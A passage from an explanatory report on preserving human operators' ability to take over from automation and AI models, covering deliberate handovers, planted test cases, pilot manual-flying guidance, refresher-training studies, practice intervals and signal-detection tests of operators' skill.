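| 4th (manual) | 112 |
| 5th | 58 |
| 6th | 40 |
| 7th (manual) | 114 |
| 8th | 56 |
| 9th | 36 |

These averages are rough because there were only ten students. But within 20 minutes of each manual period, the students were looking at the gauges less than they had just before the first one.

The detection rates are harder to interpret. With the 87.5% reliable routine, students caught 50% of its failures in the period before the first manual spell and 70% in the period after it. The rate went from 70% before the second spell to 65% after it. The routine missed only two malfunctions in each period, so ten students had 20 chances between them, and the rise from 50% to 70% means 14 catches instead of 10. Detection at this reliability did not change significantly from the first period to the last, with or without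 handovers, and Avril did not directly compare the two groups' detection rates. The follow-up therefore neither confirms nor refutes the large improvement of 1996.

Both experiments also had failures every few minutes. An operator who is more alert for 20 minutes after a handover will benefit only if a failure comes in that time, which is unlikely if failures are months apart and handovers are occasional.

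### Whether live handovers preserve skill

No experiment has shown that deliberate handovers keep an operator's skill up over months. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, reviewed 35 studies of adaptive automation, which moves work between people and machines as conditions change. None measured long-term skill retention. Two tested people's manual performance afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other suggested that people did slightly worse after adaptive automation.

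Johnson found that adaptive automation modestly improved safety measures such as handling failures, by 0.30 standard deviations overall (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). But adaptive automation often gives work to the machine when a person is overloaded, which is the opposite of a deliberate handover, so this average is weak evidence of the value of giving work back to the person.

O'Hara and Higgins (2020) were similarly cautious, even about attention, in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US nuclear regulator. The 1996 experiment was the only specific test they found of whether such systems help people manage automation failures, and they called the support "quite limited". They also visited NuScale, which was designing a plant where six operators could run up to 12 small reactors from one control room. NuScale planned to have operators periodically do normally automated tasks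 by hand to prevent skill loss. This is a reasonable precaution, but the review contains no results from it.

The indirect evidence is better. In Tatel's meta-analysis, people lost accuracy more slowly if they had occasional chances to use a skill, and several studies of pilots found that recent practice predicts manual flying performance better than total experience does. A deliberate handover gives the operator recent practice, so it probably helps. Nobody has measured how much it helps when it happens once a month among a thousand cases the model handles.

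Maintaining attention takes far more manual work than maintaining skill. In the 1996 experiment, manual monitoring took up ten of the 90 minutes, or 11%. For an operator with 1,000 cases a month, the same share would be about 110 deliberate handovers, which would reduce coverage from 99.5% to about 88%. In the follow-up, the share was 22%.

Maintaining manual skill may take only a few extra cases. At 99.5% coverage, the operator gets five handovers a month. If there are ten equally common kinds of case and they arrive at random, about six of the ten won't come up in a typical month. The designer could therefore hand over one case of each missing kind, which would add about six handovers a month and lower coverage only to 98.9%. Whether one case of each kind a month is enough is unknown, but trying it would take little extra work. For lapses in attention, adding an automatic check or making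 faults more visible will usually be a better choice than handing back a tenth of the work.

### Manual flying in airline operations

Airlines have more experience of deliberate handovers than most industries, because a pilot can switch off the autopilot on an ordinary flight. After an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encouraged US airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand. It suggested doing this during periods of low workload and outside the high-altitude airspace where aircraft fly with reduced vertical separation. It advised using the automatic systems when workload is high or a procedure requires the autopilot's precision.

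The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular with no legal force, recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly the whole departure and arrival by hand at least periodically, and potentially the entire flight. The captain decides case by case whether to fly by hand. The crew should first consider the weather, terrain, traffic, time of day, their own condition and experience, any fault in the aircraft, and the difficulty of the air traffic control instructions.

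It also recommends practising with different combinations of aids switched off. This matters because the 747 pilots in Casner and colleagues' experiment could still handle the aircraft but had trouble navigating. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but keeps the flight director, the display that shows which way to steer, practises little besides controlling the aircraft. Flying without the flight director or the moving map also gives the pilot practice in keeping track of where the aircraft is and working out what it should do next. A fraud analyst who decides a case with the model's risk score and highlighted evidence still on the screen is much like the pilot who keeps the flight director on.

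The circular advises against blanket rules, such as never flying manually at night or always doing so in clear daytime weather. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. The advice on quotas is sound, since a pilot short of hours at the end of the month might fly manually in poor conditions to catch up. But encouragement alone may achieve little, since hardly any of the 747 pilots practised with all the aids off.

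European regulators are more hesitant about practice on passenger flights. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) notes that the American circular allows for extensive manual flying in normal operations, and calls for a careful assessment of the conditions first. It lists congested airspace as a place where pilots have to use automation. It also asks airlines to track how often and how far flights deviate from their usual precision, so that they can weigh the drawbacks of manual flying against its benefits and adjust their policies. This is good advice for any designer, because live practice has drawbacks that can be measured.

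Airline policies in Europe range from requiring full automation except during takeoff and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. Comparing pilots who fly similar routes and aircraft under these different policies could provide the missing evidence on quotas.

Choosing calm conditions makes practice safe, but it means pilots practise in good weather with working instruments. A real handover may come in a storm with false airspeed readings. Live handovers can keep ordinary skills in use, but operators will have to rehearse the worst cases elsewhere.

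### Planted cases

A planted case is artificial and has a known answer, so the operator can miss it without harming anyone. Airport security uses planted cases in live work. Software adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to the X-ray images of real bags, and the screener learns afterwards that the threat was artificial. Screeners therefore see many more threats than passengers bring, and they get the regular feedback that Mackworth found helpful.

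People need this help because they often miss rare targets even when they are actively searching. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. In a 2007 follow-up, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues traced the effect to a stricter criterion for reporting a target and found no loss of sensitivity. Several remedies failed, but brief retraining periods with common targets and full feedback helped people keep a better criterion when targets were rare and feedback was absent.

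According to signal detection theory, planting faults should help an observer catch more real ones, because people report faults more readily when faults are more common. The earlier observer with a d′ of 2 caught fewer than 1% of faults when they were one event in a thousand, and 46% when they were one in ten. Adding about 110 planted faults to every thousand real events would raise the detection rate to 46% for real and planted faults alike, but would also produce about 18 false alarms for every real fault. A designer who does this has in effect decided that misses matter more than false alarms, and is using the planted faults to make the observer act accordingly.

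Planting cases works only if operators can't tell them from real ones. If planted payments always have slightly odd timestamps, analysts will learn to spot the timestamps. Planted cases also prepare operators only for the failures a designer has thought of. A fraud analyst who sees many planted card thefts may become quicker to report card theft but no better at noticing a new kind of refund scam.

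Planting cases works better with separate items, such as bags, payments or scans, than with a continuous process. Software can reveal that a gun was artificial before anyone opens the bag, but a false pressure reading in a live power plant could lead an operator to take a harmful action, or hide a real fault that occurs at the same time. Even with separate items, the system has to remove each planted case before anyone acts on it, and label it as planted so that it doesn't enter the model's training data as a real one.

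Unlike live handovers, planted faults let a designer detect poor monitoring without waiting for real failures. The designer knows how many planted faults an operator missed and can start a manual period when monitoring is poor, as in the 1996 experiment.

### What a deliberate handover costs

A deliberate handover can make today's results worse. The invented operator from the previous section gets only the five hard cases a month. If the designer gives back ten of the 45 disputed cases that the model took over, the operator's accuracy rises from 77.5% to 86.25%, but total errors rise from 4.28 to 4.51 a month. The extra practice prevents 0.44 errors on the hard cases, but returning the ten cases adds 0.68 because the operator is still worse than the model on them.

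The designer can avoid this cost by holding the model's answer back as a check. The operator decides each of the ten cases without seeing what the model would do, and the system then compares the two answers before anyone acts. The simplest rule is that the model's answer stands if they differ:

| Arrangement | Operator's accuracy | Errors on 5 hard cases | Errors on 45 disputed cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
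| No deliberate handovers | 77.5% | 1.13 | 3.15 | 4.28 |
| Ten cases, operator's answer stands | 86.25% | 0.69 | 3.82 | 4.51 |
| Ten cases, model's answer stands if they differ | 86.25% | 0.69 | 3.15 | 3.84 |

The last arrangement leads to fewer errors than either of the others, and fewer than the original 4.09 with 50 handovers. It assumes that operators learn as much from cases where their answer can't change the outcome as from cases where it can. They may not, particularly if they know which cases these are and stop trying. The company also has to pay for ten decisions it doesn't strictly need.

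A better rule would send disagreements to a second person. If each case has two possible answers and the operator and model make mistakes independently, they will disagree on about two of the ten cases each month, and the model will be right in about two thirds of those disagreements. If the system simply marked the operator wrong every time they disagreed, about a third of those corrections would be false, and the operator would gradually learn the model's mistakes, which a human fallback most needs to catch.

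Without a check, the designer can still justify the extra errors as protection against losing the model. Suppose the new version of the model has to be withdrawn for a month and all 45 disputed cases go back to the operator. At 77.5% accuracy, the operator would make 11.3 errors on the 50 cases, compared with 6.9 at 86.25%. Avoiding those 4.4 errors would offset about 18 months of deliberate handovers, which add 0.24 errors a month. The handovers are therefore worthwhile if such a withdrawal happens more than about once every 18 months. If operators relearn quickly during the month, withdrawals would have to be more frequent to justify the handovers.

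*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes this kind of handover for AI agents that divide up work and assign it to people or other agents. It suggests that such a system should perhaps occasionally accept "minor inefficiencies" by giving people tasks it would otherwise keep, to maintain their skills. Experts could also be required to write down their reasons, or what might go wrong, which would make it harder to approve a case without thinking.

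They separately propose a system for junior staff, who may never acquire the skill if AI takes over the simple tasks on which people usually learn. The system would track each person's progress and assign tasks at the edge of their ability. AI could help at first and do less as the person improves. A fraud team would then choose payments for an analyst based on what that analyst needs to learn, as well as how unsure the model is.

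The main objection to routing work to operators for the sake of skill is that it causes known harm in today's cases for an uncertain, later benefit. If 100 operators each make 0.24 extra errors a month, about 24 customers a month will have an honest payment blocked or a fraud missed so that the operators can practise. Those customers might reasonably ask why the company didn't use the better decision-maker. Hospitals face the same question when trainees treat patients, and answer it partly with supervision. Tomašev and colleagues offer a framework but no experiment, so they can't say whether the inefficiencies would stay minor. The objection is a good reason to check the operators' answers and to use live cases only when a mistake would do little harm. It is a weaker reason to do nothing, since customers also suffer when an unpractised operator gets a real handover.

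### Choosing the cases and the timing

The best cases to hand over deliberately are those where a mistake would do little harm and could be reversed, and where the decision can wait for a check. An analyst can practise on a payment that the bank can hold for an hour, but shouldn't practise on an instant transfer that nobody can recall. Among these cases, the designer should choose kinds that the operator hasn't seen recently and that resemble the model's real handovers. A minimum number of handovers, like the one in FALCON, doesn't ensure that the cases meet either condition.

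When a continuous process is handed over, the operator has to work with it long enough to learn what it is doing. Ten minutes was enough for a simulated engine display. Bainbridge's plant operators needed longer than that to get a feel for the process, so a ten-minute handover there could end before the operator understood it.

The designer also has to decide who chooses when to hand over. Johnson found that systems which switch in response to a person's performance gave the smallest and least consistent benefits, and that people can experience the switch as a correction. Operators seem to cope better when they choose the time, but many would hardly practise if it were left entirely to them. A sensible compromise is to set a minimum number of handovers for the month, let operators choose quiet moments for them, and carry over any they couldn't safely fit in. The minimum should be provisional,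 since there is no good evidence for any particular number.

Live handovers should normally be announced. People in the 1996 experiment knew when they had control of the engine monitoring, so the experiment doesn't support switching a system off without telling anyone. Doing that in live work would create a real silent failure for the sake of practice, and a planted case can test the same thing more safely. Operators can know that some handovers are deliberate without knowing which ones, which gives them a reason to treat every case as real.

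Deliberate handovers should stop whenever workload is high, something else has failed, or nobody is available to check the operator's answers. They should also stop for any operator whose accuracy has fallen too far for live cases to be a reasonable place to learn. The scheme as a whole should continue unchanged only if, after several months, operators' unaided performance has improved, or has held steady while that of similar operators without the extra cases declined. Otherwise the handovers burden customers for no benefit, and the designer should change the cases or end the handovers.

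## Scheduling practice away from live work

Operators can practise handling the worst failures in a simulator, or with old cases replayed on their usual screens, without endangering anyone. Designers can't safely switch off a real alarm for practice, and they can't wait for a storm. But simulator and replay sessions take up paid time, and they help only if the skills carry over to real handovers.

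### Choosing what to practise

Pilots who rarely fly by hand tend to keep their manual control but lose the ability to navigate and diagnose, so an obvious exercise, such as an hour of smooth landings, often isn't the most useful. In its 2022 circular, the FAA notes that accident and incident reports show a pattern in which weak cognitive skills lead to manual flying errors during abnormal events. It also warns that many hand-flown exercises are so well known and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. It suggests an unexpected task instead, such as hand-flying a visual approach from 20 miles out without a flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

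A fraud team should likewise practise on the cases its model hands over or gets wrong. A random sample of old payments would be mostly easy ones, which the analysts will never see in live work. Among the hard cases, the team should start with the rare and urgent kinds. A Norwegian emergency doctor who can expect to perform a surgical airway once in 25 years won't learn it on the job, and won't have time to look up the instructions. An analyst who can hold a payment for an hour and consult a good manual needs to memorise less.

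Exercises should also begin in the middle of the task, because most handovers do. For example, an exercise might start 40 minutes into a burst of suspicious payments, when the model has already let some through and the queue is growing. The analyst should see only what the real handover screen would show, and have to work out what has happened and what to stop first.

Some exercises should have no alarm, and others should have a misleading one. Exercises should also continue after the operator notices the fault. The main problem of the 747 pilots was that many of them kept following an instrument after noticing it was faulty, and an exercise that ended when they spoke up would have missed this.

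### What kind of refresher works

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, compared three kinds of refresher. They taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant, which took at least 13 steps and had a time limit of three or four minutes. Eighty students learned each of three versions of the task. One had a fixed sequence, another ended differently depending on temperatures in the plant, and the third required students to run two sequences at once.

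The students trained for two hours in the first week. In the second week, a quarter of them practised the start-up four times with the manual, a quarter did it once as a test, and a quarter did computer exercises about the procedure, such as putting the steps in order. The rest had no refresher. In the third week, everyone had to start the plant without help. The table gives the average number of mistakes, as a share of the possible mistakes:

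| Version of the task | Practice | Test | Computer exercises | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
| Depends on temperatures | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Two sequences at once | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |

At the end of training, the group averages had been between 11% and 27%, so the students without a refresher got much worse within two weeks. Across all three versions, refreshers reduced mistakes, and practice reduced them significantly more than a test did. The test and the computer exercises reduced mistakes about equally. But in the version that depended on temperatures, students who had done the computer exercises produced less than one litre of purified gas on average, compared with 160 litres for those who had taken the test. The students who had done the exercises may have remembered many of the steps but been unable to carry them out in time.

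These results suggest that operators should do the task rather than just think or read about it. Frank and Kluge also cite their 2014 comparison, in which a test that had people carry out the procedure worked better than a test of what they knew about it. It is less clear that practice itself is better than testing, because the practice group started the plant four times and the test group only once. Frank and Kluge conclude that a test might still be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, but both sessions took about half an hour in their experiment. An organisation with that half hour available would do better to use it for repeated practice.

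A refresher should include the other work an operator has to keep up during a handover. In *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress* (Kluge, Silbert and colleagues, 2019), 76 students did a similar start-up task while reporting the level of one tank every 50 seconds. Two weeks after training, some of them had to do a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of an unfriendly panel before they started the plant. The stress didn't reduce the plant's output, but it made these students worse at checking the tank. An operator under pressure might similarly deal with the failure on the screen and miss the next one.

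All of these students were novices, and the longest gap was a few weeks. For professionals, *Competence retention in safety-critical professions* (2020), a review by Vlasblom and colleagues, covers 40 relevant articles published since 2010, 39 on medicine and one on aviation. Most showed that competence falls over time. Retention depended on the quality of the initial training, practice or refreshers, the complexity of the task and differences between people. Vlasblom and colleagues call for more research to find the best interval between refreshers, so a designer can't take that interval from the literature.

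### Practising with a machine that fails

Operators also need practice at doubting a machine they trust. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether seeing the machine fail during training helps. They had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. Half the students also saw it miss two of the ten faults in their training, while the others saw it catch all ten.

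Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Among the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the missed fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The groups were small, but the difference was large and supports Mackworth's finding that telling people to be attentive achieves little.

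When the aid missed another fault later in the session, similar shares of the two groups failed to notice (22% and 18%). The students who had only heard the warning seem to have learned from the first miss. This suggests that people learn to watch a machine by seeing it fail, and a simulator lets them see failures before a real one harms anyone.

The training made almost no difference to another kind of error, following a wrong diagnosis. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair. Most of those students hadn't checked all the relevant readings, but a fifth had checked them all and followed the advice anyway. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which people who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more carefully but didn't watch more closely when there was no alarm.

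People seem to learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. A fraud analyst who has practised only on frauds the model missed may still accept a confident but wrong recommendation to block an honest customer, so the practice cases should include both kinds of error.

This training also leaves much of the problem unsolved. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice can't overcome complacency, and that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, even in experts. Bahner and colleagues' results are compatible with that, since nearly a fifth of the trained students still missed each fault and most of them followed the wrong advice. The students were also trained and tested on the same day, so nobody knows whether the benefit would last three months. A designer should repeat the exercise regularly and not treat it as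 a substitute for an independent check.

### How often to practise

Krakauer's curve for skill loss gives a rough interval between practice sessions. If *s* is the largest acceptable share of the eventual loss, then

interval = half-life × log₂(1/(1 − *s*))

To keep the loss below a fifth of its eventual size, an operator would need to practise a cognitive skill with a half-life of 48 days about every 15 days. A physical skill with a half-life of 106 days would need practice about every 34 days. If the operator practised only every 90 days, the loss before the next session would reach 73% of its eventual size for the cognitive skill and 44% for the physical one.

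The table also shows the effect on the analyst from the earlier example, who judges 90% of difficult payments correctly with regular practice and would eventually fall to 70% without it. The calculation assumes that each session fully restores the skill.

| Largest share of eventual loss allowed | Interval, cognitive skill | Interval, physical skill | Cognitive sessions a year | Analyst's lowest accuracy |
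|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 days | 16 days | 50 | 88% |
| 20% | 15 days | 34 days | 24 | 86% |
| 33% | 28 days | 62 days | 13 | 83% |
| 50% | 48 days | 106 days | 8 | 80% |

A designer should start from the accuracy the job requires. If 80% is good enough, the analyst can practise every 48 days. The interval also depends on how far the analyst's accuracy would eventually fall without practice. Someone whose accuracy would fall to 50% instead of 70% would need to practise every 20 days to stay above 80%, even with the same half-life.

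The same curve is a reason to spread practice out. Suppose an operator has four training days a year, and one day is enough to restore a cognitive skill. If a failure comes on a random date, the operator will have lost, on average, 44% of the eventual amount with one day every quarter, and 81% with all four days in one annual course. Spreading sessions out also helps people remember facts for longer. It was an open question whether it does the same for surgical skills when *Avoiding Surgical Skill Decay* set out to review randomised trials with medical trainees, but the percentages above don't depend on the answer.

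Real handovers count as practice too, so the designer can limit simulated cases to the kinds an operator has gone too long without seeing. At 99.5% coverage, with ten equally common kinds, a real case of each kind comes up about every two months. If cases arrive at random, a 15-day limit on the gap between cases of the same kind would require about 18 simulated cases a month across all ten kinds, and a 48-day limit about four.

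These intervals may be shorter than highly practised professionals need, since most of the people in the underlying research had only recently learned the task. In the review by Vlasblom and colleagues, novices who didn't practise after their initial training lost skill faster than other groups. Frank and Kluge also expect job experience to slow the loss somewhat, but not prevent it. They describe a theory that a learned skill stays in memory but becomes harder to access. If that is right, an experienced operator may need only a short reminder. Operators who have only ever worked alongside the model are closer to the novices, so the short intervals may suit them better.

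The calculated interval between practice sessions can depend greatly on the assumed rate of skill loss. In *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, Leonidov (2025) assumes that pilots lose half of their cognitive skill in four months, and calculates that they should practise every 1.3 months to keep 80% of it. But Leonidov also attributes a decline of about 30% over four months to Casner and colleagues, which would give an interval of 2.5 months. Casner and colleagues tested working pilots only once, so their experiment couldn't have measured either rate.

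Leonidov then recommends basic simulator sessions every three months, partly because monthly training may not be feasible. To make up for the longer gap, he adds other exercises and manual flying on ordinary flights. By the paper's curve, cognitive skill would fall to 59% after three months without practice. Nobody has tested the programme. Quarterly training may still be a sensible compromise to limit costs, but the formula doesn't support it.

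It seems reasonable to start with an interval of a month or two between sessions for experienced operators and a few weeks for new ones, then adjust it based on how well they perform at the start of each session. Their performance at the end is a poor guide because they have warmed up by then.

### What existing recency rules secure

Some industries have recency rules, which bar people from duty if they haven't done enough of the work lately. Gan and Gan describe two American examples. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter.

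The pilot rule prevents pilots from landing a plane with passengers after six months away, but it doesn't ensure much else. A pilot could make all three required landings in one day, then not touch the controls for almost three months. The rule also doesn't require pilots to navigate without the computer or work out why two instruments disagree, the skills that seem to fade fastest.

It also wouldn't identify the pilots who fly least accurately. At the rates Haslbeck and colleagues recorded, long-haul captains would make about ten landings in 90 days and long-haul first officers about seven. Both would easily satisfy the American rule, although long-haul pilots were the less accurate group.

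The reactor rule requires 56 or 60 hours on shift each quarter. This keeps operators familiar with the plant, its equipment and their colleagues, but they could spend all those hours watching a plant that runs normally. For abnormal events, American regulations separately require an annual operating test and annual practice on specified events, in a simulator where necessary. A year is a long gap for a cognitive skill, although licensed operators probably retain more skill than the novices in most studies.

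An operator who falls short of the minimum must work 40 supervised hours on shift before returning. This is probably enough to learn what the plant has been doing and to get used to the routine again. But the operator gets no practice with failures if the plant runs smoothly that week.

If a company applied the reactor rule to its fraud team, it would count hours at a desk. At 99.9% coverage, a full-time analyst would easily meet the requirement with about three handovers a quarter. The company would do better to count the cases of each kind that the analyst has decided without the model, and to limit the time since the last one. Gan and Gan suggest combining a minimum amount of unaided checking with a periodic test and a supervised return. They would derive the minimum from the share of errors people have to detect, instead of choosing a number of hours.

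A quota for manual flying in a simulator avoids the main objection to quotas on ordinary flights, which is the risk to passengers. It can still waste time if the number is wrong.

### Why retraining after a failure comes too late

An organisation might prefer to save the cost of regular practice and retrain its operators when the model fails. But the operators would have to do the work before the training took effect, and without practice their skill would continue to fade. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill they need at the start:

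skill at the start ≥ requirement / *q*^(*L* − 1)

Here *q* is the share of skill that survives each period, and *L* is the number of periods before new training starts to help. In their example, people lose 10% of their skill per period and training takes four periods to help. Someone who starts with exactly the required skill, set at 1, has 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 for the next three decisions. To meet the requirement on all four, they have to start with 1/0.9³, or 1.372 times the requirement.

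Skill in this formula has units of d′², like the evidence in Gan and Gan's model of a failing checker. Suppose reviewers have to detect at least half of all errors, with the same 5% false-alarm rate and the same small amount of evidence that untrained people have. Reviewers who start by detecting exactly 50% of errors would detect only 41% by the fourth decision. They would have to start at about 60% to stay above half throughout.

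The reserve of skill that reviewers need grows quickly with the delay before training helps. If that delay were eight periods, they would need 2.09 times the required skill. A silent failure makes the delay longer.

The formula assumes that no other training is about to take effect and that people learn nothing from the manual work they do during the failure. They probably learn something, so the true requirement may be lower. It is also lower if the model is back within a few periods, or if the organisation can pause the work or bring in qualified people. A bank that can hold suspicious payments for two days needs a smaller reserve than one that has to decide in seconds.

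When operators practise at regular intervals, their skill is lowest on the day before a session, and the model may fail on that day. The designer should therefore check that operators would have enough skill in reserve to take over then, because an average over the whole cycle would hide a shortfall.

### What a simulated case is worth

The hypothetical operator gets only five hard cases a month while the model handles the 45 disputed ones, and together they make 4.28 errors. If the designer adds ten simulated cases a month, and these give as much practice as real ones, total errors fall to 3.84. That is as low as the total when the operator instead gets ten live cases with the model's answer as a check.

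Simulated cases may be worth less than real ones, so the table repeats the calculation with lower values:

| Value of a simulated case, compared with a real one | Operator's accuracy | Errors on the 5 hard cases | Total errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.5% | 1.13 | 4.28 |
| A quarter | 81.0% | 0.95 | 4.10 |
| Half | 83.3% | 0.83 | 3.98 |
| The same | 86.25% | 0.69 | 3.84 |

Even if a simulated case is worth only a little over a quarter of a real one as practice, the system makes fewer errors than the 4.09 a month it made before the model took over the 45 cases. Simulated practice also adds no errors on today's cases, unlike unchecked live practice, but it takes up operators' time. If a simulated case takes 15 minutes, 100 operators would spend 250 hours a month on practice. This would prevent 44 errors if a simulated case were worth as much as a real one, or about 30 if it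 were worth half as much. The practice would be well worth the time if each error cost thousands of pounds, but not if each cost ten pounds.

Evidence that skills carry over from simulators is encouraging but limited. Gan and Gan cite medical research from 2011 in which simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific skills. They add that designed exercises may not reproduce the range of cases people meet in routine work. In *What should I do now?*, 24 trainee chemical technicians refreshed their emergency skills in virtual reality. They then made fewer errors and responded faster in emergency scenarios, but these scenarios can't show how they would perform in a real emergency.

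The laboratory studies of refreshers have a similar limitation. Students practised a procedure in a simulator and later repeated it in the same simulator, which tests whether they can still do the same task. Frank and Kluge (2017), in *Adaptive transfer in work settings*, distinguish this from using existing skills to solve a new problem, which real handovers often require. When Casner and colleagues gave Boeing 747 pilots unfamiliar failures, those who said they had practised with puzzling instruments did no better than the others. Simulated practice may therefore prepare operators for a familiar kind of failure nearly as well as a real case would, but help very little with a new kind. Varying the exercises should help, as the FAA's advice to include unexpected scenarios implies.

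Practice can also make people worse at the real job, which psychologists call negative transfer. *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety‐Critical Professions*, which draws on interviews with training experts, notes that few studies have examined it and that many of those took place in unrealistic settings. Signal detection theory suggests, for example, that if half of a fraud team's practice payments are fraudulent but only a tenth of the real handovers are, analysts may learn to report fraud too readily and block honest customers.

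Replayed cases have an advantage over a flight simulator, because the analyst can use the same screen and information as in live work. But the company may not know the right answers, since it may never find out whether a customer whose payment it blocked was honest. A practice set limited to cases with clear outcomes could therefore leave out the most ambiguous ones, which are often the ones the model hands over. The company could ask several experienced analysts to judge some of these cases independently, and use their disagreements in training. It should do this while it still employs people who learned the work before the model took over most of it.

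## Testing whether operators can still take over

A company can give its analysts plenty of practice and still not know whether they could take over from the model. Training records show what training the company provided, and a good month's results mostly reflect the model's performance. To find out, the company has to present the analysts with a model failure and observe how they respond.

### A test procedure

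Gan and Gan propose a procedure for testing whether operators can still take over, but they don't present it as validated. The tester first specifies the failure, because the result depends on which errors operators have to catch, what information they would still have and how much time they would get. "The model goes down" is too vague. A fraud team might instead specify that the model is unavailable for a day, and that analysts can see the payment record but no risk score and have two minutes to stop each stolen-card payment.

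The test cases should resemble the ones operators would face in the kind of failure being tested. If the model fails because fraudsters have changed their methods, the analysts will face unfamiliar payments, so last year's routine cases would be too easy. The tester then removes the model's help, including less obvious help such as sorting the queue by risk.

Operators should get cases they haven't seen before, with answers that someone else has established independently. Real errors are often too rare to fill a test, but the company can insert known errors into cases it has already verified. It should also include many cases without errors and count false alarms, since an operator who flags everything will catch every error. The company should repeat the test with comparable cases after measured intervals, and record how many handovers and how much practice each operator had in between.

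This procedure measures what operators can do after an announced handover. In a silent failure, the model stays on the screen giving wrong answers, which can be worse than having no model. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each judged ten past intensive-care cases. When an AI's predictions were most accurate, participants told emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, participants did 96% to 120% worse. Nearly all the participants were students, but the effect is large enough that a tester should include a round with the model switched on and wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also treats taking over from a failed system and detecting its errors as different kinds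 of oversight, so an operator could be good at one and bad at the other.

Neither round shows whether operators would notice a failure after months of routine work. If half the test cases contain errors, people will report errors more readily than when errors are rare, so the test will overestimate how many they would normally catch. Planting faults in live work gives a better estimate. At one planted fault per operator per week, a company can collect 100 results about a team of 100 in a week, but needs almost two years to collect that many about one person.

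### What a score means and how precise it is

The test results give d′, the measure of how well a person tells errors from clean cases:

d′ = *z*(share of errors detected) − *z*(share of clean cases flagged)

Here *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, 1.282 for 90% and −1.645 for 5%. To detect 90% of errors while flagging 5% of clean cases, an operator therefore needs a d′ of 1.282 + 1.645, or 2.93. An operator who detects only half of the errors and flags the same share of clean cases has a d′ of 1.645.

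The table compares these two with a third operator, who catches 90% of errors by flagging far more cases:

| Operator | Errors detected | False alarms | d′ | Errors this person would detect at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 90% |
| B | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | 46% |
| C | 50% | 5% | 1.645 | 50% |

B is slightly worse than C at telling errors from clean cases, but a company that counted only detections would rate B as highly as A.

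Gan and Gan calculate that with 100 error cases and 100 clean ones, C's d′ has a standard error of about 0.25. C falls short of the 90% standard by about five times that much, so a test of this size can easily identify C as unfit. The test is much less useful near the pass mark, because someone whose true d′ is exactly at the standard, 2.93, will score below it about half the time. To keep the chance of passing someone below the standard to 5% or less, the company would need a pass mark of about 3.4, which means detecting about 96% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate.

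The test is also too imprecise to show one period's decay. At the 15% loss per period in Gan and Gan's example, C would detect about 45% of errors after one period instead of 50%, and d′ would fall by 0.12. The difference between two tests of this size has a standard error of about 0.35. It would take about eight periods for d′ to fall by twice that standard error, and by then C would detect only a quarter of errors. A company that waits for a clear drop in one person's scores will therefore act far too late.

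Larger tests help, and clean cases are usually the easiest to add. With 400 of them instead of 100, the standard error falls to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of false alarms. The company can also pool results across operators. Testing about 36 operators twice would be enough to show the one-period decline in their average, even though the decline would be too small to detect in any one operator.

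Noise can also make skill seem to fade faster than it does. If a company uses each operator's first score to predict the second, some of the high first scores will have been lucky, and the luck won't carry over. Gan and Gan suggest scoring each test in two halves. The company can then compare how well one half predicts the later test with how well it predicts the other half from the same day.

The same cases can show whether operators add anything to the model. The d′² values of independent sources of evidence add, so C (d′² of 2.71) and a model with a d′² of 6.25 should together reach 8.96 and detect 91% of errors, compared with 80% for the model alone. If C and the model together also detect only 80%, C is probably going along with the model's answers. It is also worth scoring the model alone on recent cases, because a fall in its d′ can reveal a failure that nobody has noticed.

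### Answers that come too late

Gan and Gan's model covers detection but not speed, so a company has to add a time limit. The simplest way is to score the outcome at the deadline. If a payment goes through after two minutes unless an analyst stops it, a fraud the analyst spots after three minutes counts as a miss. If the system blocks the payment by default, an honest payment the analyst clears after three minutes counts as a false alarm.

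Counting late answers as misses can change the result a lot. Suppose an analyst detects 90 of 100 frauds, but 20 of those detections come after the payment has gone through. The analyst has stopped 70% of the frauds and fails a 90% standard, even though their judgement was good enough to meet it. An average response time would hide this, because a few very quick answers can offset the late ones.

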